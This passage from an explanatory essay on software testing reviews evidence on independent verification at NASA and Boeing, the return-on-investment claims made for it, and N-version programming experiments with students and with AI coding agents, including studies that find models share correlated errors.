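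Using the same data to compare authors' tests with classmates' tests on the authors' own programs would be unfair to the authors, because they may have already fixed the faults their tests found. Suppose a student's first version has ten faults, and the student finds and fixes five before handing it in. An equally good classmate would also have found five of the ten, including three of the same ones. On the submitted program, the author's tests find none of the remaining five faults and the classmate's find two. The classmate looks far better, although each would have found half of the original faults. A fair comparison requires freezing the program before its author starts testing.

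Experiments that supply the program avoid this problem, but none of the testers wrote the code. Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, had 59 experienced professionals look for faults in a small program using seven methods. Working alone, they found about a third of the known faults on average, even though none of them had a personal stake in the code. The most effective methods used pairs of people who tested separately and then pooled their findings.

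### What an author's own bias adds

People who did not write the code also prefer to confirm that it works, so using a separate tester does not by itself remove positive test bias. A tester from another department who tries a few ordinary orders and then approves the delivery function shows the same bias as the developer. The case for a separate tester therefore has to rest on how much writing the code adds to that bias.

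In the delivery example, the addition is easy to see. Finding the fault requires trying an order of exactly 50 euros and expecting the right fee.

| | Tries only 30 and 80 euros | Also tries 50 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "over 50 euros" as the developer did | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Reads "over 50 euros" correctly | Misses the fault | Finds the fault |

Experiments on positive test bias measure which inputs people choose, and those choices determine a tester's column. The developer is already in the top row, where even a sincere attempt to break the function misses this fault, but an independent tester may be in the bottom row.

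Having written the code may also help or hinder a person's choice of test inputs. Programmers may not think to test a situation that they forgot when they wrote the code, but they also know which parts were difficult and can aim their tests at them. Calikli and Bener treat it as fact that testing one's own code triggers confirmatory behaviour, and rely on this when they apply findings about testers to developers. The premise is plausible, but their fault records cannot be used to test it, because they do not compare the same person testing their own code and somebody else's. The 12 testers whom Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed worked in dedicated teams, so their accounts do not show whether the premise is true either.

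An experiment with pairs of programmers could settle much of this. Each would write a program from the same specification and submit it before testing it. The experimenter would then randomly assign each person to test either their own program or their partner's, and would record the inputs they chose separately from the results they expected. If programmers testing their own work chose equally revealing inputs but wrote down wrong expected results, someone else's list of expected results would remove most of their disadvantage. If they avoided the revealing inputs, a checklist of awkward cases or a tool that generates inputs might help as much as a second person.

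## Studies of independent verification in safety-critical software

For decades, NASA has paid separate teams to check its most important software. Two studies of this practice compared projects with and without an independent team. At the Goddard Space Flight Center, independent checking made projects much more expensive and did not improve the finished software, but at Virginia Tech, developers with an independent team found faults earlier and spent about half as much effort removing them. In both studies, the independent team added both a second reading of the requirements and a second round of checking, so neither study can show which mattered more.

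### Four satellite projects at Goddard

In *Methodology Evaluation*, a 1981 workshop presentation, Page compared four programs that Computer Sciences Corporation had written for Goddard. The programs supported satellites from the ground, so lives did not depend on them. Two projects began in mid-1978 and had no independent team. The other two began in October 1979 and had one. A typical project of this kind took eight staff-years, produced about 57,000 lines of code and employed five or six people at a time.

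The independent team averaged 1.1 full-time workers and peaked at three, with six people taking part over 14 to 16 months. They checked the requirements and the design, ran their own system tests, and reported every problem they found without fixing any. They worked for the same contractor as the developers, in a different part of the company, so they lacked the full managerial independence that IEEE describes.

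Independent verification helped most clearly with the requirements, the specification that a project starts from. The share of recorded faults due to ambiguous or misread requirements was 84 to 90 percent lower than on the earlier projects, and few surprises about requirements came up late. Verification brought no comparable improvement in the design. Faults that spanned several parts of a program made up 26 and 23 percent of design faults on the verified projects, compared with 23 and 18 percent on the earlier ones.

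Page also hoped that the team would expose faults sooner. The table shows the percentage of each project's recorded faults found at each stage. Acceptance testing is the last round of tests before the software goes to the group that maintains it.

| Stage at which the fault came to light | Earlier project 1 | Earlier project 2 | Verified project 1 | Verified project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and tests of single parts | 67.0 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 63.6 |
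| System testing | 14.8 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 18.9 |
| Acceptance testing | 14.8 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Maintenance and operation | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The last two rows together give the share of errors found after acceptance testing began, which was 15.6 and 17.5 percent on the verified projects and 18.2 and 23.0 percent on the earlier ones. Page had wanted this share to halve. The whole decrease was in the share found during acceptance testing, and the share found in operation was, if anything, slightly higher on the verified projects.

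The verified projects also had higher fault rates in operation than the usual 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand lines. Two of the rates can be calculated from Page's figures, at about 0.9 for the second verified project and 0.3 for the first earlier one. The verified programs had been in maintenance and operation for only five and six months, compared with 25 and 14 for the earlier ones, so more of their faults might still have been undiscovered, which makes the comparison slightly worse for verification. Page expected few more to appear, because users of such software normally prompt nearly all corrections within six months.

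Together, the two verified projects took about 85 percent more staff time per line of code than the two earlier ones. Part of that gap comes from the choice of comparison projects. The developers on the verified projects needed 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, about 30 percent above the average of 1.7 for twelve similar projects. Adding 16 to 18 percent for the checkers brings the total to about 2.6, roughly 50 percent above average. The two earlier projects must therefore have taken unusually little staff time. Even so, the developers' productivity fell three times as much as Page had expected from dealing with the checkers, though Page also blames "some other problems".

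### Two groups with the same requirements at Virginia Tech

Goddard's four projects each built a different program, a weakness that researchers at Virginia Tech avoided by giving two groups the same requirements. *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences* (Arthur and Groener, 1997) dates the study to the autumn of 1995. One group had independent checkers, who used a modified form of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES), a US Army verification method. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for the work. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) brought it to a wider readership.

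Arthur and Nance report that both projects included verification, but only one had it done independently. This makes the study more relevant to a developer who already tests carefully and wonders what a separate tester would add.

Arthur and Nance report that the group with independent checkers detected faults one phase earlier, for example during design instead of coding, and halved the effort of removing them. Its development process also varied less, a statistically significant difference, and its documentation was much better because the checkers kept insisting that developers address the discrepancies found. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) adds that the group's finished system was "substantially more robust" when tested for correct operation.

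Quicker removal is probably a result of earlier detection rather than a separate benefit. A developer who learns during design that "over 50 euros" excludes 50 only has to correct a sentence, whereas after coding they have to change the function, its tests and perhaps the help page. If the checkers found faults one phase earlier, removal would have become quicker even if nobody had become better at fixing them.

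The study's main weakness is that it had only one group of each kind. A better designer in the group with checkers could have produced much the same results. Statistical tests on the faults can show that the two groups differed, but they cannot separate the effect of the checkers from the effect of the people in each group. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the work a "quasi-experiment" and describes it partly as a rehearsal for a true experiment, which would cost more.

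### Why the two comparisons disagree

| | Goddard | Virginia Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Projects compared | Two with independent checkers, two earlier ones without | One group with independent checkers, one without |
| Task | Four different programs | The same requirements for both groups |
| Fault records cover | Coding onwards | Every phase |
| When faults came to light | Slightly earlier | About one phase earlier |
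| Effort of correcting them | No saving on late corrections | About half |
| Finished software | No better in operation | More robust |

The studies disagree partly because they recorded faults differently. Goddard's formal fault records began with coding, so if a checker noticed an ambiguous requirement during design and the customer clarified it, that fault never entered the data. Goddard's measure of early discovery therefore missed the cases in which checking requirements helps most. Those cases would appear only as an unexplained shortage of requirements faults later on, which Goddard did find. The Virginia Tech researchers recorded faults in every phase and could observe the shift to earlier discovery directly. The two studies may therefore have detected the same effect for requirements faults.

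The studies conflict on effort and on the finished product. At Goddard, faults found after acceptance testing began took the same relative effort to correct, on average, with or without an independent team. On all four projects, these faults' share of the total correction effort was about 2.8 times their share of all faults.

Page offers inexperience as one explanation, admitting that "we made many mistakes" in using independent checkers for the first time. Page expected a method to start suiting its environment only at about the third attempt. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, a paper from Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory on the same kind of comparison, also limits its negative conclusion to "these cases". But inexperience cannot be the whole reason, because the Virginia Tech checkers were also trying a newly modified method.

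Project size is a more plausible explanation. Page thought that independent checking would pay for itself on ground software of 10 to 12 staff-years, somewhat more than the usual eight, and on flight software of 5 to 6 staff-years. Checkers need a fixed amount of time to learn a system, and a small project has few faults to justify it. Goddard's developers also averaged four years of experience with this type of software, so they may have left fewer misunderstandings for a newcomer to find.

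The working conditions were poor too. Developers and checkers competed for time on computers that they could lose to satellite operations at short notice, and the customer's manager had to settle twice as many complaints. Page called the experiment "a management headache". Two groups in a university study would not have had these problems, but a company that sets up an independent team will face similar ones, so Goddard's costs are probably a better guide to a first attempt than Virginia Tech's savings.

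### What the Space Shuttle's verifiers found

Independent verification of the Space Shuttle's flight software, in which a fault could kill the crew, began in 1988. The published studies describe what the verifiers found but have no comparison group.

The smaller study, *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997), examined a set of programs that updated the Shuttle's flight data on the day of launch. It counted 695 faults in 100 reports by the verifiers. For five of the nine components, the developers followed the standard sequence of documents and the verifiers could review everything. The verifiers found 88 percent of the faults in those components before coding began. For the other four, some or all of the early documents were missing, and the verifiers found 25 percent of the faults before coding began.

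Neal and colleagues conclude that verification is most cost-effective when it starts with the requirements. The comparison supports this less than it seems, because verifiers who never receive a requirements document cannot find faults in it. The researchers also had no data on cost or severity, and they counted only the faults that the verifiers found. The verifiers reported just 18 faults during integration and system testing, which the researchers take as a sign that few costly faults remained. But the verifiers may equally have missed such faults, and the project did not track faults into operation. One of the authors worked for Intermetrics, the company that had done the verification.

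*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) draws on fuller records for the flight software itself. Between 1988 and mid-1999, the verifiers opened 777 issues and graded each by severity.

| Severity | What the problem could affect | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: loss of control, explosion or another hazard | 18 |
| 2 | The mission's objectives | 7 |
| 3 | Something the crew would notice, or a graver problem that was very unlikely to occur | 139 |
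| 4 | Nothing the crew would notice: small departures from the requirements, paperwork | 380 |
| 5 | Programming style and maintenance | 233 |

Almost four in five issues were too minor for the crew to notice. Of the 164 more serious ones, 64 needed no change, usually because the software was right and a document was unclear. Another 20 were questions about whether the developers had tested something, and sometimes they had. The remaining 80 led to a correction or a planned change, and Zelkowitz and Rus count 13 of those as possible faults that could have endangered a mission.

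Two of the most serious issues resemble the gap in the shop's rule about vouchers. The Shuttle carried a primary flight program and a backup from a different contractor. The backup's requirements left out part of what should happen when a mission is aborted, and the two programs handled that part differently. The verifiers could see the difference because they examined both programs.

The developers would eventually have found some of the 80 problems themselves, and the records cannot show how many. But the verifiers raised 33 of the 80 after the developers had released the software to NASA, so the developers' own testing had missed those. Five of the 33 were severity 1. NASA and others would still have tested the software for about a year before it flew, so they might have caught those five before a mission.

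The developers, who had tested thoroughly, found 886 faults in the primary flight software at the early stage and 209 later, across ten releases. The verifiers raised 24 early issues and 27 late ones of severity 1 to 3. They added one issue for every 37 faults that the developers found early, and one for every eight that they found late. These ratios overstate the verifiers' contribution, since about half of their serious issues required no change to the software. The pattern would still be expected if developers find the easy faults first and a second group is most useful for finding those that remain.

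### How independent the Shuttle's verifiers were

The outside verifiers worked for different companies from the developers, but they shared offices with them and mostly evaluated the developers' tests instead of running their own. Each development contractor already had its own verification group with separate management, so the outside verifiers were a second check. Budget limits confined them to the most critical functions, particularly those used in ascent and descent. They covered 15 functions in 1988 and six from 1992.

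The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) classed this arrangement as "modified" independence because developers and verifiers received both direction and funding from the same part of NASA. Zelkowitz and Rus rate its financial independence more highly because the verifiers had their own budget within the Shuttle programme. Both descriptions can be true, because the developers could not spend the verifiers' money, but a programme short of funds could cut it.

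Unlike most testers, the verifiers could block a release, because each one needed their signature to certify that no critical issue remained unresolved. They used this power selectively. Serious issues stayed open for 284 days on average, and one stayed open for 3,049. Any change to working flight software might introduce a new fault, so NASA preferred to leave a harmless fault alone until someone had to edit that part of the program anyway. The number of faults a team corrects is therefore a poor measure of its verifiers' influence.

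Independent verification may also prevent faults, a benefit that counts of detected faults miss. Air Force representatives told the National Research Council that the mere presence of capable verifiers gives developers a reason to work more carefully. This claim is plausible but hard to test with project records, because a low fault count could mean that the developers made few faults or that the verifiers missed them.

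### Fewer dangerous faults after 1988

Shuttle flights carried nine severity 1 faults in software released before 1988, when the outside verifiers arrived, and only one in later software, in code that never ran. Zelkowitz and Rus treat this as evidence that independent verification worked.

Verification would be expected to produce such a change, but much else changed in the same years. The Challenger explosion in 1986 had led NASA to re-examine the whole programme. The developers were also improving. By NASA's cut-off for early detection, about a year before release, they had found 71 percent of the faults in the first release after 1988 and 87 percent of those in the tenth. That improvement may be overstated, because the newest releases had been in use for the shortest time and any fault discovered later would lower the percentage.

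A shortage of new code is a less convincing explanation for the fall from nine to one. Developers changed about 404,000 lines over nine of the later releases, nearly as many as the 450,000 lines in the program's permanent core. That gave them plenty of opportunity to introduce dangerous faults, which someone either prevented or caught. The verifiers' own list includes several faults that might otherwise have reached flight, but too few to credit the verifiers with the whole fall.

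Independent verification of the Shuttle's software cost 3 to 3.5 million dollars a year in the late 1990s, about 3 percent of the budget for developing and assuring the software. If the annual cost had been the same since 1988, each of the 80 serious problems would have cost between 400,000 and 500,000 dollars to find. That is a low price if even one of them would have destroyed a Shuttle, but it would be absurdly high for finding a problem in the shop's delivery function.

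### Claims about return on investment

Advocates of independent verification often argue that it pays for itself because a fault costs more to correct the later it is found. They divide the estimated cost of the corrections a project avoided by the cost of the verifiers, and the results vary enormously.

| Source of the estimate | Saving for each dollar spent on verification |
|---|---|
| Radatz (1981), verification from the start of coding | 0.20 to 0.28 dollars |
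| Radatz (1981), verification from the requirements onwards | 0.92 to 1.80 dollars |
| Rogers and colleagues (2000), NASA software | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| A NASA study from 2008 | 1.5 to 12 |
| NASA's verification facility, 2006 | 83 |

Arthur and Nance cite the two results by Radatz, and Zelkowitz and Rus cite the one by Rogers. The 2008 range comes from *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, a consultant's presentation (Hunt, 2012). The NASA team behind the range could not identify a common method of calculation, and even case studies that used the same method gave different answers. Analysts also define return on investment differently. Some divide the saving by the cost, while others subtract the cost from the saving before dividing. A saving of 92 cents per dollar spent is a return of 0.92 under the first definition and a small loss, -0.08,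 under the second.

NASA's verification facility arrived at 83 to 1 in its report for 2006, and used it to claim a benefit of 1.6 billion dollars in a single year. The calculation had four steps:

1. It gave each issue a multiplier, meaning how much more the correction would cost in operation than at the stage where the verifiers raised the issue. For requirements the multiplier was 200 and for design it was 40.
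2. It added up the multipliers. The 794 requirements issues contributed 158,800, and all 2,239 issues together came to 186,505.
3. It divided 186,505 by 2,239, which gives 83.
4. It multiplied the year's spending on verification staff, 19 million dollars, by 83.

The third step produces an average cost multiplier of 83 for corrections, so a correction that cost one dollar would have cost 83 dollars later. The fourth step applies this multiplier to the cost of finding issues, not the cost of correcting them. To calculate a return on verification, NASA would have needed the cost of a typical early correction, which the calculation does not include.

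The return on verification depends on how much an early correction costs, as an invented example shows. Suppose verification costs 100 million dollars and raises 2,239 issues, and that correcting them in operation would cost 83 times as much as correcting them early. If an early correction costs 1,000 dollars on average, the saving is about 184 million dollars, or 1.84 dollars for each dollar spent on verification. If an early correction costs only 100 dollars, the saving falls to about 18 million and verification loses money.

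The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have noticed any of the issues until the software was in operation. Hunt observes that most estimates of return do the same. This assumption is clearly too generous for the Shuttle, because the developers found so many faults on their own. If they had found each issue one stage after the verifiers did, the average multiplier would fall below 3. The return depends on the share of the verifiers' findings that every other check would have missed. Littlewood and colleagues measured the same overlap between checks, fault by fault, in the signalling experiment.

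The multiplier of 200 for requirements also needs checking, because it accounts for 85 percent of the total. On Goddard's four projects, correcting an error during operation took 7 to 10 times as much effort as correcting one during coding. But Goddard had no comparable records of corrections during the requirements stage, so its data neither support nor refute a factor of 200.

Hunt also calculates how many faults verification must catch to break even. Hunt assumes that verification costs 30 percent of development, that correcting a fault in operation costs as much as writing 100 lines of code, and that the verifiers catch every fault that would otherwise have reached users. Verification then breaks even if the software contains three such faults per thousand lines. Hunt assumes that software normally contains seven to ten, and concludes that verification is worth its price. Goddard's programs,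 however, averaged 0.5 to 0.6. Even at the 16 to 18 percent that Goddard paid for its checkers, verification would break even at 1.6 to 1.8 faults per thousand lines, about three times what these programs contained.

This inference fits what Page observed. A team that tests its own work well leaves few faults for an independent team to find, so savings on corrections alone are unlikely to justify the independent team's cost. The justification then depends on the damage a remaining fault could do. Hunt firmly supports independent verification but likewise says it is "about critical safety and functionality more than cost".

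Counts of averted disasters are also hard to interpret, because a flaw that could have caused a disaster would not necessarily have done so. In the mid-2000s, the acting director of NASA's verification facility told SpaceNews that its engineers had caught 248 flaws in six years that could have caused the loss of a mission. In the Shuttle records, verifiers placed 18 issues in the most severe category, but eight of them turned out to need no change.

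### Projects that NASA could not afford to verify

NASA set up an agency-wide verification programme in 1993, partly on the National Research Council's recommendation. The programme chooses projects by how likely their software is to fail and how bad the consequences would be. This rules out a simple comparison between verified and unverified projects, because the verified ones are riskier to begin with and might have more failures even if verification helped a great deal.

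Funding has also limited which projects receive independent verification. NASA OIG's 2014 audit, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, found that the agency had selected 17 projects for verification that year but could pay for only 13. The other four were three Earth-observing missions and a communications satellite. Their managers had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it.

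The auditors attributed part of the shortage to the programme's building in West Virginia. NASA had given a university corporation 10 million dollars to construct it, then spent more than 82 million over 20 years running and maintaining it, though NASA did not own it. The auditors found no legal obligation to pay those costs. They estimated that cheaper premises could free up to 9.7 million dollars between 2015 and 2018 for checking software, so even a separate budget does not ensure that the money goes on verification.

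### Boeing's Starliner test flight in 2019

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station without a crew. The capsule had taken the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, so its mission clock was wrong by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, it fired its thrusters as if it were later in the flight and used so much propellant that it could not reach the station.

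Because of the failure, engineers searched the software for other faults while the capsule was still in orbit. They found one in the sequence for discarding the service module, the section that carries the main engines. The fault could have caused the module to hit the capsule shortly before re-entry. Boeing sent up a correction, and the capsule landed safely two days after launch.

A joint NASA and Boeing review concluded that both faults could have been detected before the flight and that several layers of checking had missed them. Boeing had tested the mission in segments, and its test of the launch phase stopped at about the point where the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the wrong clock would have affected the flight. The review led to 80 recommendations, including stricter software reviews and a test of the whole mission before every flight, on as much of the real hardware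 as possible. NASA officials acknowledged that they should have supervised Boeing's software work more closely.

Boeing's own testers would probably have noticed the clock fault without outside help if they had let the simulation continue, much as the coding agent that wrote TinyMonOS caught one of its own faults by starting the whole machine. An outside team could have pointed out the gap between the segments, but one that mainly reviewed Boeing's test results would have seen a series of passing results.

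## Experiments with separately written versions of one program

The comparisons at Goddard and Virginia Tech could not separate the value of a second reading of the requirements from the value of a second round of checking. Researchers can isolate the second reading by giving many programmers the same specification, keeping them apart and running all their programs on the same inputs. A second reader would expose most of the first one's mistakes if the programs fail on different inputs, but would often repeat them if the programs fail on the same inputs. Three experiments, the latest in 2026, all used the specification for the Launch Interceptor Program, which examines radar data and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat.

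Some engineers already had separately written versions of a program vote on the output, a method called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Some researchers also proposed testing programs with little effort by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed. The second program then serves as the test oracle for the first.

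### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the same program in Pascal. The students could consult any reference book but not one another. Each received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for every program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a reference program, counting even one wrong result as a failure.

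Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026), a blog post on this line of research, calculates that independent failures would have made two or more programs fail on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and two inputs each made eight programs fail.

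Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the 1,000,000 test inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One of these shared faults concerned three points on a straight line. A program can recognise such a line by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 of the tests that the second one failed.

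Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they describe to a weak grasp of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification. An earlier research team had already used the specification, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities that had come up. A second reader can therefore repeat a mistake even when the specification is clear.

### The dispute with Avizienis

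Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an originator of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the 27 students had worked too casually and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their findings.

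According to the published figures, Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs. The average in one of the UCLA experiments was 27 percent, although that team may have picked difficult inputs on purpose.

The critics also cited their own six-program experiment, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested those programs for independence, and that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

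Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that the experiment should not have counted cases where programs failed in different ways, because a vote produces a wrong answer only if a majority of the programs make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which cannot produce an answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's objection is stronger for a tester comparing two programs, because somebody will investigate if the programs give different wrong answers. Counts of coincident failures therefore set an upper limit on how many failures such a comparison would miss.

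A NASA team largely settled the main question in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The team collected the same kind of data on 20 programs, written at four universities using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and again found that the failures were not independent. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors.

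With voting, groups of three programs failed about 18 times less often than single programs in Knight and Leveson's data, and 30 times less often in NASA's. But multiplying the failure rates of separate programs did not correctly predict the reliability of the group. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify that calculation for the most critical systems. US aviation rules, for example, are usually taken to allow one failure in a billion hours of flight, and a million test inputs provide very little evidence about events that rare.

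### Checks written before and after seeing the code

Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, asked 24 students to write self-checks, pieces of code that examine a program's results while it runs. Each student first wrote checks from the Launch Interceptor specification alone, then received an existing program and added more checks, this time with access to the code.

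The students differed greatly in how well they designed checks, and many checks raised false alarms. In general, the specification-based checks alone detected fewer errors than the two kinds combined, because reading the code led students to errors that their first checks had missed.

This conflicts with the rule that a tester should never see the code. Suppose the shop's delivery function rounds each order to a whole number of euros before comparing it with 50. A tester who has only the written rule has no particular reason to try an order of 49.60, but one who has seen the rounding will try it. The order of work probably matters, though. The students had settled on a set of checks before they saw any code, so the experiment supports reading the code after choosing an initial set of checks. It had no group that saw the code from the start, and such a group might have adopted the programmer's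 interpretation of the specification.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

When people had to write the code, few projects could afford to write the same program three times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. The study used five agent systems and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model received the original specification and 15 worked examples, and wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 random tests.

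Individually, the agents did better than the students. Of the agents' 48 programs, 27 (56 percent) never failed on a million inputs, compared with 6 of 27 in 1986. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so some of this gap may come from comparing agents with students.

The agents' failures were not independent either. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Failures remained correlated across different languages, companies and agent systems, and many pairs of programs from different companies failed on exactly the same inputs.

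Most of the overlap came from one geometric calculation. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 3, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 5. If the given radius is 4, the points fit, but the faulty programs calculate that they do not.

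Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explains a smaller group of failures, in which two ways of comparing an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the experiment's rounding rule. It explains the circle failures less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer. There the agents seem to have shared a mistake in geometry, much as the students did. The researchers list overlapping training data among the limits on the programs' independence, so the agents may well have learned the mistake from the same texts.

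### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

A single bad program accounts for much of the fall. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is 56 percent of the roughly 18,597 failures (48 × 387.44) across all 48 programs. The other 47 averaged 173 failures, not far above 131. Voting neutralised the bad program, but a longer entrance test would have done so too, because a program that fails on about 1 percent of inputs has a 12 percent chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

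Almost all the remaining failures come from a fault that made programs fail on the same 419 inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing it. A group of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its programs have the fault, which would be true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. That gives an average of 130.96 failures per group (5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296), close to the reported 130.99. If 18 programs did share the fault, the effect of voting splits as follows.

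| Source of the failures | Average for one program | Average for three that vote |
|---|---|---|
| The fault shared by 18 programs | 157 | 131 |
| All other faults | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed practically everything that was peculiar to one program and barely touched the shared mistake. The reason is general. If a proportion s of all programs contain a fault, the chance that a majority of three contain it is

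3s² − 2s³

If a fault is in 10 percent of programs, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen programs share it is 2.8 percent. If it is in 37.5 percent, as with the circle, the chance is about 32 percent. If it is in 60 percent, the chance is 65 percent, so a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program.

Voting reduced failures 18-fold for the students' programs but only threefold for the agents', although one bad program caused about half of all failures in 1986 as well. The two sets of programs differed in how widely they shared mistakes. In 1986, 44 percent of the coincident failures involved only two programs, and no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. If the inference above is right, nearly all of the agents' coincident failures involved 18 of the 48 programs. One specification and one run per configuration are not enough to show that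 this holds for agents in general.

### How often different models make the same error

A broader study suggests that the overlap is common. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with several attempts at each. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest by voting in groups of three and five. They measured the result by dividing the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent.

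| Members of the group | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models was clearly better than asking one model repeatedly, but it still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Errors also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a team would most want an independent check.

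Reading the faulty programs made the overlap look even larger. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. One shared misunderstanding can therefore make programs fail in different ways. This may explain an apparent conflict with *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which reports that different models tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task. The survey also notes that the models' bugs often overlap with common human mistakes, so involving a human colleague may not entirely prevent shared errors.

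For some tasks there may be no correct version to compare with. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines 114 benchmark tasks that the models it studied consistently failed. Recurring causes include solving the wrong problem, incomplete algorithms and mishandled edge cases.

A test with a wrong expected answer lets a faulty program pass only if the program gives that same wrong answer, so failing on the same input is not enough. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When two of 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Some agreement above 33 percent is expected, because exam writers include wrong options that are meant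 to tempt. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, so a different brand name does not guarantee a usefully different model.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same in models that judged which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Errors were about as closely correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small model that anyone can download was 0.07.

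Nogueira and colleagues' finding that their stronger models had more distinctive failures does not necessarily contradict this, because they compared those models mostly with weaker ones. Their least correlated pair combined the strongest model with one of middling ability, while pairs of strong models gained only moderately from voting. In both studies, the models that differ most in their errors also tend to differ in ability.

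Correlation puts a ceiling on what more models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. At a correlation of 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, but the comparison favors the humans because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so errors shared by most people did not count as errors.

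### Comparing versions instead of voting

Someone who works with one coding agent and wants a second opinion may do best to switch to a stronger agent first. No combination of models in Nogueira and colleagues' study beat the strongest model on its own, and in the Launch Interceptor experiment none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A second model is still useful when there is no reliable way to tell which model is strongest for the task.

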